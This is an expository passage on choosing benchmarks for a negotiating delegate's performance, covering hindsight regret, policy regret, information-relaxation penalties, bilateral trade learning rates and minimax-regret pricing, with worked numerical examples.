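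*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of offers. In the first ultimatum game experiment, published in 1982, one responder turned down 1.20 German marks out of 4, or 30%. Most responders reject offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*.

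Responders refuse offers less often as the sums grow. *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (List, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) used much larger stakes than earlier experiments and found that refusal rates approached zero. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that responders accept equal splits more often than slightly unequal offers.

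A version of the running example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the seller knows the item is worth 100 to the principal, so there is a gain of 60 to share. Suppose also that the seller accepts a share *s* of that gain with probability 2*s*, which reaches 1 at an equal split. The seller then refuses a 20% share 60% of the time and a 40% share 20% of the time, roughly as in the experiments.

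- At the edge of the bargaining range, the principal would pay 40 and gain 60. This seller never accepts that offer.
- The best reply maximises 60(1 − *s*) × 2*s*, which peaks at *s* = 1/2. The delegate should offer 70, for a certain gain of 30.
- The clairvoyant plan uses the lowest share the seller would accept on that particular day. The acceptance rule implies that this minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50%, so it averages 25%. Someone who knew it would pay 55 on average and gain 45.

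A delegate that gains 30 from this seller therefore obtains 50%, 67% or 100% of the "hindsight" value, when that value is taken to be 60, 45 or 30 respectively. The choice between 45 and 30 depends on whether the evaluator counts the seller's minimum share that day as part of the seller's type or as chance. The prophet in the previous section, who foresees every buyer's offer, follows a clairvoyant plan.

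One could avoid the figure of 60 by defining the reservation price as the worst price the seller would actually accept. That price is harder to find than a cost, and it can depend on how the evaluator measures it. In some of the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues reviewed, responders had to state their minimum before they saw the offer, and they were less willing to accept offers than responders who reacted to one. An evaluator who asks counterparts for their limits in advance may therefore underestimate what a delegate could have obtained.

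The refusal rates also come from games in which the responder can see the whole sum. Sellers who don't know what the item is worth to the buyer can't work out their share of the gain, so they may have less reason to refuse a low but profitable offer.

### How the counterpart would have reacted

Suppose a buyer's delegate opens at 40, the seller comes down from 90 to 70, and they settle at 65. An evaluator wants to know whether opening at 55 would have been better. The evaluator can't tell from the transcript, because the seller's later moves were replies to an opening of 40. If the delegate had opened at 55, the seller might have conceded more quickly, or might have concluded that the buyer was desperate.

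*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) distinguishes two definitions of regret that apply here. External regret changes only the delegate's current move and keeps the counterpart's reactions as they were. Policy regret, a term the paper introduced, lets the counterpart react to the alternative moves from the beginning.

Let *g*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the principal's gain in round *t* after the delegate has made the moves *x*₁ to *x*ₜ. The gain can depend on earlier moves because the counterpart may remember them. For an alternative sequence of moves *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the definitions are:

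- external regret = the largest possible value of Σ *g*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ) − Σ *g*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)
- policy regret = the largest possible value of Σ *g*ₜ(*y*₁, …, *y*ₜ) − Σ *g*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

Each sum runs over all rounds. The evaluator must specify which alternative sequences are allowed. If the counterpart ignores past moves, the two definitions give the same number.

They can differ greatly if the counterpart remembers earlier offers. Suppose a delegate buys one item from the same supplier in each of ten months. Each item is worth 100 to the principal and costs the supplier 40. In the first month, the supplier accepts any offer of at least 40. If that first offer was 60 or more, the supplier accepts any offer of at least 60 in later months. If it was below 60, the supplier takes offence and insists on 90 from then on.

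The delegate opens with 40 and gains 60. It then pays 90 nine times and gains 10 each time, for a total of 150. Its external regret is zero even if the evaluator allows every possible sequence of offers, because the supplier would not have taken less than 40 in the first month or, after that opening, less than 90 in any later month. A delegate that offered 60 every month would have gained 400, so the policy regret is 250. The edge of the bargaining range would give 600, which no sequence of offers could have earned from this supplier.

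Arora and colleagues use a similar counterpart to prove that no learning method can guarantee low policy regret in general. The player's first move determines all of its later losses, so its external regret is zero, but its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

A player can keep policy regret low if the counterpart remembers only a limited number of recent moves. The player divides the rounds into blocks longer than the counterpart's memory, repeats one move throughout each block, and judges the move by its average result. After the first few rounds of a block, the counterpart is reacting only to the move being tested. With a fixed number of moves to choose from, this method limits policy regret to roughly *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. In a negotiation, a delegate testing whether generous offers build goodwill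 has to keep making them long enough for the counterpart to respond.

A delegate can also have low external regret because it made all its alternatives bad. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds a move the counterpart always punishes and keeps playing that move. Every other move would have done equally badly in the next round, so the algorithm has almost no external regret despite its terrible result. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the counterpart adapts.

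A counterpart can exploit a learner that minimises external regret. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) cites a 2018 result about repeated auctions with one seller and one buyer. The buyer used a standard type of learning algorithm whose average external regret tends to zero. The seller could still extract the full value of the trades, more than it could have taken from a strategic buyer.

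### Why finding out looks like a waste

Someone who already knows the counterpart's secret has no reason to try to discover it. Comparing a delegate's choices with that person's plan can therefore make a sensible question look like a mistake.

In the original example, the seller's cost is 40 or 80. Suppose the delegate can pay 5 for a market report that reveals the cost before it makes its one offer. With the report, the principal gains 55 from the low-cost seller and 15 from the high-cost seller, or 35 on average. Without it, the best offer gains 30 on average. The ex-ante optimal policy is to buy the report, but the hindsight-optimal plan never includes it because that plan already uses the true cost. An evaluator who checks each move against that plan will record the purchase as an error in every negotiation. Average regret for the whole negotiation still ranks the policies correctly,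 at 5 with the report and 10 without.

A well-known puzzle about a tiger behind one of two doors has the same structure. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) gives a version in which opening the safe door is worth 100 and opening the other is worth nothing. Listening reveals where the tiger is and reduces the payoff by 1. Choosing blindly is therefore worth 50 on average, listening first is worth 99, and already knowing where the tiger is is worth 100. Listening gains almost all the value of knowing, but a person who already knew would never listen.

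Computer programs that plan by hindsight optimisation can make this mistake. For each possible state of the world, the program works out the best plan as if that state were known, then averages the results for each first move. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) notes that the method never gathers information deliberately, because it assumes that the uncertainty will resolve itself. If the delegate in the example could wait a day at no cost, the method would value waiting at 40, since it assumes that the delegate will know the seller's cost tomorrow. It would value the report at only 35. The delegate would wait, learn nothing, and face the same calculation the next day.

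The value of 40 for waiting assumes that the delegate makes a different offer for each cost, which it can't do today and won't be able to do tomorrow. Researchers who write game-playing programs call this error strategy fusion. *MAPLE* (2026) explains that the error arises when a program searches each possible state separately, and describes a remedy, which is to build a single search tree for all the states a player cannot tell apart.

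Hindsight optimisation works better when information arrives without the agent having to seek it. *Shared Autonomy* applies it to robots that help a human operator, whose continual inputs reveal their goal. Some negotiations are similar, because a counterpart that makes frequent offers reveals something about its limits even if the delegate doesn't ask.

### Charging for foresight

*Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) develops a general way to correct the hindsight benchmark. The method lets an imaginary decision-maker see information that a real one would not have, but imposes a penalty for using it. The penalty must average zero for anyone who acts without the extra information.

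For the seller whose cost is 40 or 80, a suitable penalty is the gain from an offer against the actual seller, minus the average gain from the same offer over the prior. Offering 40 gains 60 from the low-cost seller, nothing from the high-cost seller and 30 on average, so the penalty is 30 against the low-cost seller and −30, a refund, against the high-cost seller. Offering 80 gains 20 from either seller, so its penalty is zero. The next table shows what the imaginary decision-maker can earn with no penalty, half of this penalty and all of it.

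| Penalty | Offer 40 to low-cost seller | Offer 40 to high-cost seller | Offer 80 to either seller | Average of the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Half | 45 | 15 | 20 | 32.5 |
| Full | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

With the full penalty, knowing the seller's cost no longer helps, and the benchmark falls from 40 to 30, the ex-ante optimal value. Half the penalty produces most of that drop.

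Any penalty that meets the zero-average condition gives a benchmark at least as high as the ex-ante optimal value. The imaginary decision-maker can ignore the extra information and follow the ex-ante optimal policy. Its penalties then average zero, so it earns that policy's value, and its best plan earns at least as much.

The correction also restores the value of finding things out. If the delegate can buy the report for 5, the penalty must cover what the report reveals as well as what an offer earns. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2019) gives the general formula, with one term for each. After the report, the best offer is worth 60 or 20, with an average of 40. The penalty for buying it is therefore 20 when the cost is low and −20 when the cost is high. Either way, the imaginary decision-maker ends up with 40 − 5 = 35 if it buys the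 report and at most 30 if it doesn't, so it now buys the report, as a real delegate should.

Calculating the full penalty requires knowing the value of the best policy. Brown and Smith (2022) point out in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that anyone who knew this value wouldn't need a bound on it. In practice, analysts base the penalty on an approximation. They simulate many scenarios, find the best penalised plan for each one, and average the results.

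Even a rough penalty can greatly tighten the limit on a delegate's policy gap. Suppose a delegate without access to the report earns 28 on average. Comparing this with the hindsight value of 40 shows only that its policy gap is at most 12, whereas the half penalty lowers this limit to 4.5. Brown and Smith describe bounds without penalties as often quite weak. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, explain that this is because perfect information is quite valuable in many problems.

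### The best fixed offer over many sellers

The remaining meaning of hindsight applies to a series of negotiations. The evaluator looks back over all of them and finds the single offer that would have earned the most if the delegate had made it every time.

With only one seller, the best fixed offer is that seller's cost, so the benchmark averages 40. With two sellers, both have low costs a quarter of the time, and offering 40 then earns 60 per negotiation. Both have high costs another quarter of the time, and offering 80 then earns 20 per negotiation. In the remaining half of cases, the sellers' costs differ, and offering 40 earns 60 from one and nothing from the other, or 30 per negotiation. The benchmark therefore averages 35 with two sellers. It averages about 30.7 with ten and approaches 30 as the number of sellers grows.

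The best fixed offer over a long series therefore earns the ex-ante optimal value, not the hindsight-optimal value of 40. A delegate that offers 40 to every seller has almost no regret against the best fixed offer, but an average regret of 10 against the hindsight-optimal deals. An evaluator who reports only that a delegate had "low regret in hindsight" could mean either comparison.

This benchmark is useful when a delegate has to learn the odds from experience. Researchers then ask how quickly its total regret grows with the number of negotiations, *T*. If regret grows in proportion to *T*, the average loss per negotiation stays constant. If it grows as *T*^(2/3), a thousandfold increase in *T* multiplies total regret by 100, so the average loss falls to a tenth.

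### Learning to set prices for other people

Much of the recent work on this question concerns repeated bilateral trade. In each round, an intermediary, such as a ride-hailing platform, meets a new buyer and seller and sets the prices at which they can trade. In most of these papers, the intermediary tries to maximise the buyer and seller's joint gains, so the results do not directly measure how well a delegate serves one side.

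In *Bilateral Trade*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues (2021) studied an intermediary that posts a single price to both traders. They call their benchmark the best fixed price in hindsight. However, when the traders' values come from a fixed distribution, the benchmark is ex-ante, because it averages over that distribution before the price is chosen. In the seller example, it corresponds to 30 for any number of sellers, not to 30.7 for ten.

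If both traders reveal their values after each round, the intermediary's regret grows as *T*^(1/2). If the intermediary sees only whether each trader accepts the price, regret grows as *T*^(2/3), provided that the buyer's and seller's values are independent and do not cluster too tightly around particular numbers. If either condition fails, regret can grow in proportion to *T*. With tightly clustered values, for example, only one exact price may work well, and the intermediary has almost no chance of finding it. These rates describe the worst case over the possible distributions of values, which links them to the minimax regret criterion.

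Four papers from 2026 change the benchmark, the information or the goal:

- **A stronger benchmark.** An intermediary can sometimes pay the seller more than it charges the buyer, if it covers these subsidies with profits from other rounds. Lunghi, Piccinato and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Benchmark for Online Bilateral Trade*, build on an earlier finding that this flexibility can double the gains from trade. As a result, all existing algorithms that balance the budget in every round have regret proportional to *T* against the new benchmark. Their own algorithm limits it to about *T*^(3/4) when values do not cluster too tightly.
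- **More information.** Jin (2026), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Bilateral Trade under Semi Feedback*, considers an intermediary that learns one trader's value and whether the trade took place. This includes a buyer or seller that sets the prices itself and knows its own value. Regret against the best fixed price is about *T*^(2/3), even if values follow an arbitrary sequence, as long as the budget balances overall. The goal is still to maximise joint gains.
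- **Interest on earnings.** In Ma, Song and Tong (2026), *Optimal Online Learning in Bilateral Trade Through Interest*, the intermediary sees only whether trade occurs, but it earns interest on its profits and can spend the proceeds on later subsidies. With a high enough interest rate, the best achievable regret against the best fixed price falls from about *T*^(3/4) to *T*^(5/7).
- **The intermediary's own profit.** Castiglioni, Lunghi and Marchesi (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Profit Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, study an intermediary that keeps the difference between the two prices. Its regret against the best fixed pair of prices is about *T*^(2/3), the same rate as for a seller who only has to learn what buyers will pay.

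That simpler pricing problem is the closest to a delegate's. A seller who posts a price to a stream of new buyers learns only whether each one accepts, as does a buyer's delegate that makes one offer to each new seller. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit Kleinberg and Leighton (2003) with the original *T*^(2/3) limit for this case.

All of these rates require new traders in each round, whose values do not depend on earlier prices. Under that condition, external regret and policy regret are the same. A delegate that buys from one supplier every month cannot rely on these rates, because the supplier may remember its first offer.

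## What is the benchmark when nobody knows the odds?

The best offer to the seller whose cost is 40 or 80 depends on whether the chance of a low cost is above one third. A principal who is buying something for the first time may have no basis for judging whether it is. In that case, there is no single ex-ante optimal policy to compare a delegate with.

The usual substitutes rank policies by their worst case. As before, *u*(π, θ) is the expected value of policy π against a counterpart of type θ, and *h*(θ) is the hindsight-optimal value. There are three common criteria:

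- Maximin value: choose the policy with the highest worst-case value, which is the smallest *u*(π, θ) across all types.
- Minimax regret: choose the policy with the lowest worst-case regret, which is the largest *h*(θ) − *u*(π, θ).
- Competitive ratio: choose the policy that secures the highest share of the hindsight-optimal value in the worst case. This share is the smallest *u*(π, θ)/*h*(θ).

*The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2024) traces maximin performance and minimax regret to the statisticians Wald and Savage, respectively, and the maximin ratio to the computer scientist Karp. Like the maximin ratio, prophet inequalities guarantee a share of the hindsight value, but they assume that the delegate knows the probability distribution of each offer.

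### The 40-or-80 seller with unknown odds

The criteria disagree even in this small example. Suppose first that the delegate must settle on one offer.

An offer of 80 always gains 20, while an offer of 40 may gain nothing, so maximin value favours 80. Minimax regret favours 40, because offering 40 loses at most a deal worth 20, while offering 80 could mean paying 40 too much. The competitive ratio favours 80, because that offer secures at least a third of the hindsight value and an offer of 40 may secure none.

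The delegate can improve its worst-case regret and its worst-case share by choosing its offer at random. If it offers 40 with probability *r* and 80 otherwise, it gains 20 + 40*r* on average from the low-cost seller and 20 − 20*r* from the high-cost seller. Its regret is 40(1 − *r*) with the low-cost seller and 20*r* with the high-cost seller. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at *r* = 2/3, where both are 13.3. The delegate's shares of the hindsight value are (20 + 40*r*)/60 and 1 − *r*, and the worst-case share is highest when these are equal, at *r* = 2/5, where both are 0.6. Randomising cannot improve the worst-case value, because any chance of offering 40 lowers the gain from the high-cost seller.

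| Policy | Average gain if cost is 40 | Average gain if cost is 80 | Worst-case regret | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 40 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Offer 80 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Offer 40 two times in three | 46.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0.33 |
| Offer 40 two times in five | 36 | 12 | 24 | 0.6 |

*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) expresses regret in a choice between two options as the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss. Losing the high-cost seller costs 20 and overpaying the low-cost seller costs 40, so the minimax-regret delegate accepts twice the probability of making the first error.

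No policy can guarantee a gain above 20, a regret below 13.3 or a share above 0.6. When the chance of a low cost is one third, both offers gain 20 on average, so no mix of them gains more, and the average hindsight value is 33.3. A policy that beat any of the three limits would have to gain more than 20 on average at these odds. The lowest possible worst-case regret therefore equals the largest information gap that any odds can produce, 13.3.

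### Setting a price without a prior

Most research on these criteria concerns a seller who sets a price for one buyer, so suppose the delegate is selling an item that is worth nothing to its principal. The buyer accepts any price up to *v*, the item's value to the buyer, so the hindsight-optimal gain is *v*. A buyer's delegate faces the same problem in reverse. For example, buying from the 40-or-80 seller is equivalent to selling to a buyer who would pay 60 or 20.

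If the buyer's value can be anything between 0 and 1, only minimax regret is informative, because no policy can guarantee a positive gain or a positive share of the hindsight value. A delegate that sets a fixed price *p* can lose a buyer whose value is just below *p*, for a regret of almost *p*, or charge *p* to a buyer who would have paid 1, for a regret of 1 − *p*. The worst-case regret is the larger of the two, so the best fixed price is 1/2, with a regret of 1/2.

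Bergemann and Schlag (2008), in *Pricing without Priors*, showed that a seller who wants to minimise regret should choose its price at random from a range that starts above zero. This lowers the worst-case regret to 1/e, or about 0.37. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, gives a short proof, which runs as follows for values between 0 and 1:

1. The delegate draws its price from the range 1/e to 1, with density 1/*p*. This is a valid density because ln 1 − ln(1/e) = 1.
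2. A buyer whose value *v* is at least 1/e accepts every price up to *v*. The expected gain is the integral of *p* × 1/*p* from 1/e to *v*, which is *v* − 1/e, so the regret is exactly 1/e.
3. A buyer whose value is below 1/e refuses every price. The regret is *v*, which is less than 1/e.
4. No policy can do better. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value is at least *p* is 1/(e*p*) for every *p* from 1/e to 1. Any price in this range then gains 1/e on average, and any lower price gains less. The buyer's value averages 2/e, so every policy has an average regret of at least 1/e, and its worst-case regret cannot be lower than its average.

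The third step shows why the seller ignores buyers with low values: losing them causes little regret.

The competitive ratio becomes informative when the buyer's value has a positive minimum. Eren and Maglaras (2008), in *Monopoly Pricing with Limited Demand Information*, solved the problem for any list of possible values *p*₁ < *p*₂ < … < *p*ₖ. The delegate should secure the same share *c* of every value. To secure *c* of the lowest value, it charges *p*₁ with probability *c*. A buyer with the next value up also accepts one more price, *p*₂, which must add *c*(*p*₂ − *p*₁) to the expected gain. The delegate therefore charges *p*₂ with probability *c*(1 − *p*₁/*p*₂), and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so

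*c* = 1 / [1 + (1 − *p*₁/*p*₂) + (1 − *p*₂/*p*₃) + … + (1 − *p*ₖ₋₁/*p*ₖ)].

With values of 20 and 60, this gives 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, as before. The earlier example of an item worth 64 had possible gains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Each of the six doublings adds 1/2 to the denominator, so the guaranteed share is 1/4. Even a delegate that knew the odds in that example could obtain at most 25% of the hindsight value. Those odds were the worst possible ones, and a delegate that didn't know them could have done just as well.

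If the buyer's value can be any number from 1 to *h*, the sum of the steps becomes the integral of 1/*p* from 1 to *h*, which is ln *h*. The guaranteed share is then 1/(1 + ln *h*). It is 59% if the highest possible value is twice the lowest, 30% if it is ten times, and 18% if it is a hundred times. Competition between buyers raises the guaranteed share. *Robust Auction Design with Support Information* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes, 2023) finds that a seller with two buyers can guarantee about 75% for a twofold range and 40% for a tenfold range.

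Hartline also derives formulas for how the best policy under each criterion scores on the other two. The next table shows the results of applying those formulas to a buyer whose value is between 1 and 100.

| Policy | Worst-case gain | Worst-case regret | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin value (always charge 1) | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Minimax regret | 0 | 36.8 | 0% |
| Competitive ratio | 0.18 | 82.2 | 18% |

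The policies differ because they protect against different losses. Hartline explains that the cases with the least to gain determine maximin value and those with the most to lose determine minimax regret, while the competitive ratio protects proportionally at every scale.

### Negotiators who minimise regret

Linhart and Radner (1989) brought minimax regret to two-sided bargaining in *Minimax-regret strategies for bargaining over several variables*. They studied the sealed-offer game, in which buyer and seller trade at the midpoint of their prices, and extended it to cover quantity as well as price. Each trader minimises its maximum regret, measured against the profit it could have made "with the wisdom of hindsight". In every version, they found a minimax-regret strategy that is linear in the trader's own value or cost, and they judged the remaining regret not "unacceptably" large.

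Traders who follow this approach don't need to agree on probabilities. *Minimizing Regret when Dissolving a Partnership* (Athanassoglou, Brams and Sethuraman, 2008) points out that they only need to know the range of possible values. The paper applies the method to two equal partners who submit sealed bids to buy each other out. If the price is the midpoint of the bids and values lie between 0 and 1, every partner with a value between about 0.42 and 0.58 bids exactly 0.5, so the business can go to the partner who values it less. This doesn't happen if the price is always the higher bid or always the lower one.

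In the sealed-offer game, the minimax-regret bid turns out to be familiar. Suppose values and costs lie between 0 and 1 and the seller's lowest possible ask is 1/4. A buyer with value *v* who bids *b* can regret the bid in two ways:

- The ask may be just above *b*, in which case the buyer loses a deal worth almost *v* − *b*.
- The ask may be 1/4, in which case the buyer could have bid 1/4 and paid (*b* − 1/4)/2 less.

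The worst-case regret is lowest when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2. The same equation gave the buyer's rule in the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium, where both sides believed that values were uniformly distributed. Its solution is again *b* = (2/3)*v* + 1/12. In that equilibrium, *b* − 1/4 measured how many deals the buyer would have closed anyway, whereas here it measures how much lower the seller's ask might have been. The two quantities are proportional when asks are evenly spread.

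Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu, Kachani and Maglaras (2013), in *Revenue Maximization via Sequential Bilateral Negotiations*, proved a general version in which the buyer's and seller's values can have different ranges and the price can be any fixed weighted average of the bid and the ask. If each side knows only the range of the other's values and minimises its maximum regret, their equilibrium bids are the same as if each believed every value in that range was equally likely. Linhart (2001), in *Bargaining solutions with non-standard objectives*, had already shown that the minimax-regret solution is unique, and that it matches the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium when the two ranges coincide. Traders who maximise expected profit, by contrast, face infinitely many equilibria and have no way to coordinate on one.

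The theorem covers only fixed bids, so evaluators can't rely on it in general to get an ex-ante benchmark by assuming a uniform prior and calculating the best policy. In the pricing problem, randomising lowers the worst-case regret from 1/2 to 1/e, but a seller with a uniform prior gains nothing from it on average.

The equivalence can also fail when only a few values are possible. Suppose an item is worth 100 to the principal and the seller's cost is 0, 45 or 60. If these costs are equally likely, the best offer is 60, which gains 40. The fixed offer with the lowest worst-case regret is 45. Its regret is at most 45, compared with at most 55 for an offer of 0 and at most 60 for an offer of 60.

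The theorem doesn't make a uniform prior accurate either. Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu and colleagues simulated a seller who had 250 to 750 units and assumed that buyers' values were uniformly distributed, and compared its revenue with that of a seller who knew the true distribution. The seller who assumed a uniform distribution earned 87% to 100% of the informed seller's revenue when the true distribution was normal, but as little as 33% when it was skewed.

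*Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2004) considers software agents that act for people and know only which types their counterparts might be. If the numbers of agents, actions and types are finite, an equilibrium always exists in which each agent minimises its maximum regret, but the agents may have to randomise instead of using fixed strategies.

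### What the criteria expect of a delegate

Minimax regret and the competitive ratio both use the hindsight-optimal deal to choose a policy, but a delegate can do as well as possible by either criterion without reaching that deal. Against the 40-or-80 seller, for example, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 13.3. A delegate that always offers 80 has a worst-case regret of 40, so it could have avoided 26.7. If the rules require a fixed offer, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 20, so the same delegate could have avoided only 20. This avoidable regret serves the same purpose as the policy gap when the odds are known.

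The hindsight comparison is useful because it separates what Eren and Maglaras call "bad market conditions" from "bad decisions". A high-cost seller limits the principal to a gain of 20, whatever the delegate does. Maximin value depends only on this case, so it leaves out the 40 that the principal would overpay by offering 80 to a low-cost seller.

Some researchers, such as Hartline, compare a policy with the best policy for the true odds rather than with the hindsight-optimal deal. If the odds could be anything, both comparisons lead to the same choice of policy in these pricing problems, because the worst cases are those in which every buyer has the same value. Someone who knew the odds in such a case would also know the value.

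The choice between regret and ratio depends partly on scale. Hartline prefers the ratio when values could be very small or very large, because worst-case regret grows without limit as the highest possible value rises. Intermediaries such as estate agents often charge a percentage of the price, so a principal may already judge an intermediary's performance proportionally.

A ratio, however, depends on what counts as zero. Suppose the principal will receive an unrelated payment of 20 whether or not the delegate makes a deal, and the evaluator includes it. The hindsight values rise to 80 and 40, and the delegate should now offer 40 half of the time instead of two-fifths of the time, even though the negotiation is the same. The minimax-regret policy does not change. Hartline answers that trade has a natural zero, the outcome if there is no deal.

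Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option the delegate doesn't choose can change which of the others it should choose. Suppose the delegate has time to approach only one seller and must make a fixed offer. A second seller would sell the item for 50 if the first seller's cost is 80, but has nothing to sell if that cost is 40.

| Option | Regret if first seller's cost is 40 | Regret if first seller's cost is 80 | Worst-case regret |
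|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 40 to the first seller | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Offer 80 to the first seller | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Approach the second seller | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Adding the second seller raises the minimax-regret offer from 40 to 80, although the delegate still deals with the first seller. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that critics have recognised this problem since Savage's original paper. It adds that pairwise comparisons by maximum regret can form a cycle, with each option beating the next.

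Minimax regret does satisfy a weaker consistency condition. New options cannot change the choice among the old ones if, in every situation, some old option is at least as good as any new one. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this among the conditions that characterise a minimax-regret rule. The second seller changed the choice because it was the best option when the first seller's cost was 80. Someone who uses minimax regret to evaluate a delegate must therefore decide which options count, even among those a sensible delegate would reject.

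A principal may not have to commit to one criterion. Anunrojwong and colleagues looked for pricing policies that score well on all three criteria, measuring each score as a percentage of the best possible under that criterion. When the seller knows the average of buyers' values and an upper limit on them, one policy scores at least 92% on all three. Policies designed for a single criterion can score 68% or less on another. If the seller knows only lower and upper limits, the best compromise guarantees 58% on each criterion. Against the 40-or-80 seller, offering 40 about 42% of the time also scores at least 58% on each.

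### Guarding against implausible cases

A delegate that prepares for the worst case may give up a lot to protect against something that almost never happens. Suppose that, unknown to the delegate, 99% of sellers have a cost of 40. Offering 40 would then gain 59.4 on average, while the minimax-regret policy gains 46.3, the competitive-ratio policy 35.8 and the maximin-value policy only 20. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) likewise argues that worst-case analysis of algorithms can be too pessimistic, can rank algorithms in the wrong order, and has no way to express which inputs are realistic.

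One reply is that a made-up prior may be no more realistic. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns against "incredible certitude", or firm conclusions that rest on unsupported assumptions. It recommends considering every possibility the evidence leaves open and choosing among actions with a criterion such as minimax regret. This is an argument against inventing odds, so it doesn't answer someone who has good reason to think that high-cost sellers are rare.

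Kasberger and Schlag (2022), in *Robust Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, offer a more practical reply, which is to rule out implausible cases before choosing a bid. They start from the idea that people often know what will not happen even when they can't say what will. A bidder finds the bid that minimises the worst-case loss and checks which situations produce that loss. If those situations are implausible, the bidder excludes them and recalculates, stopping when none of the remaining worst cases can be excluded.

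They tested bids of this kind on data from a laboratory experiment and from timber auctions. Loss is how far a bid's payoff fell short of the payoff from the best bid against the actual distribution of rival bids, as a percentage of the largest payoff the bidder could have obtained. Their best-performing method lost 3.1% in the laboratory and 1% in the timber auctions, while the real bidders lost 10.5% and 6.6%. The standard equilibrium bids, which require much more information, lost 4.2% and 1.2% where they could calculate them. Preparing for the worst case therefore lost little in these auctions, at least after the bidder had excluded some possibilities.

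The same approach works for the 40-or-80 seller. If the principal is sure that at least half of sellers have low costs, the delegate should always offer 40, because that is the best offer for any share of half or more. If the principal is sure only that at least a fifth do, the delegate should offer 40 with probability 5/6. Its expected gain is then at most 6.7 below that of the best policy for the true odds, half the previous limit of 13.3.

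Against the hindsight-optimal deals, however, the lowest possible worst-case average regret is still 13.3, because odds of one third, where the information gap is largest, remain possible. Once a principal can exclude some odds, the two benchmarks lead to different policies, and only the comparison with the best policy for the true odds rewards the delegate for using what the principal knows.

The result can depend on which possibilities the principal rules out. *Robust Competitive Ratio for Deterministic Monopoly Pricing* (van Eck, Kleer and van Leeuwaarden, 2025) studies a seller who knows the mean and variance of buyers' values and must set a fixed price. The price with the best competitive ratio falls as the variance grows if those values have no upper limit, but if they have one, the price rises once the variance is large. A principal who avoids stating a prior may therefore still have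 to defend a judgement about the highest price anyone would pay.

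## Which information and tactics should the best policy be allowed?

The ex-ante optimal policy is the best policy open to the delegate, so an evaluator has to decide which policies count as open. Against the seller whose cost is 40 or 80, the benchmark is 30 if the delegate knows only the odds and makes one offer. It rises to 37 if the delegate could have paid 3 to learn the cost, and to 40 if it could have tricked the seller into revealing it for nothing. A delegate that gains 30 therefore has a policy gap of 0, 7 or 10, depending on what the evaluator thinks it could and should have done.

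### Information the delegate could have gathered

In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. His answer was the value of perfect information. For the seller whose cost is either 40 or 80, this value is the information gap of 10, so the principal should pay up to 10 to learn the cost before making an offer.

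Suppose a search reveals the cost, as the market report did earlier, but for a fee of only 3. A delegate that searches gains 57 or 17, an average of 37. A delegate that offers 40 without searching still falls 10 short of the hindsight-optimal value on average. But if the evaluator counts the search as available, 7 of that shortfall is policy gap and 3 is information gap.

Whether the search is worth its price depends on the probability *q* that the cost is low. Searching is worth 17 + 40*q*, offering 40 is worth 60*q*, and offering 80 is worth 20, so searching is best when *q* is between 7.5% and 85%. Outside that range, the delegate is already sure enough of the cost to make an offer without searching.

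Information that wouldn't change the delegate's offer has no value. Suppose the two costs are equally likely and the search is right 60% of the time. After a high result, there is still a 40% chance that the cost is low. That is above one third, so the delegate should offer 40 whatever the result, and the search is worthless. If the search is right 80% of the time, the delegate should offer 40 after a low result, gaining 48 on average, and 80 after a high result, gaining 20. The overall average is 34, which is 4 more than without the search.

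The delegate may also be able to learn from the seller's replies. Suppose it can offer 40 and raise its offer to 80 if the seller refuses, but a refusal ends the talks a quarter of the time. If the low-cost seller accepts 40 at once, this plan gains 60 from the low-cost seller and 15 on average from the high-cost seller, or 37.5 overall.

A low-cost seller who expects the second offer of 80 won't accept a first offer below 70, because waiting gives it a three-quarters chance of gaining 40, an expected gain of 30. A delegate that opens at 70 then gains 30 from the low-cost seller and 15 from the high-cost seller, for an average of 22.5. It would do better to offer 40 once and convince the seller that the offer is final. An evaluator who thinks a delegate should have tested the seller with a low offer therefore needs evidence about how such sellers respond.

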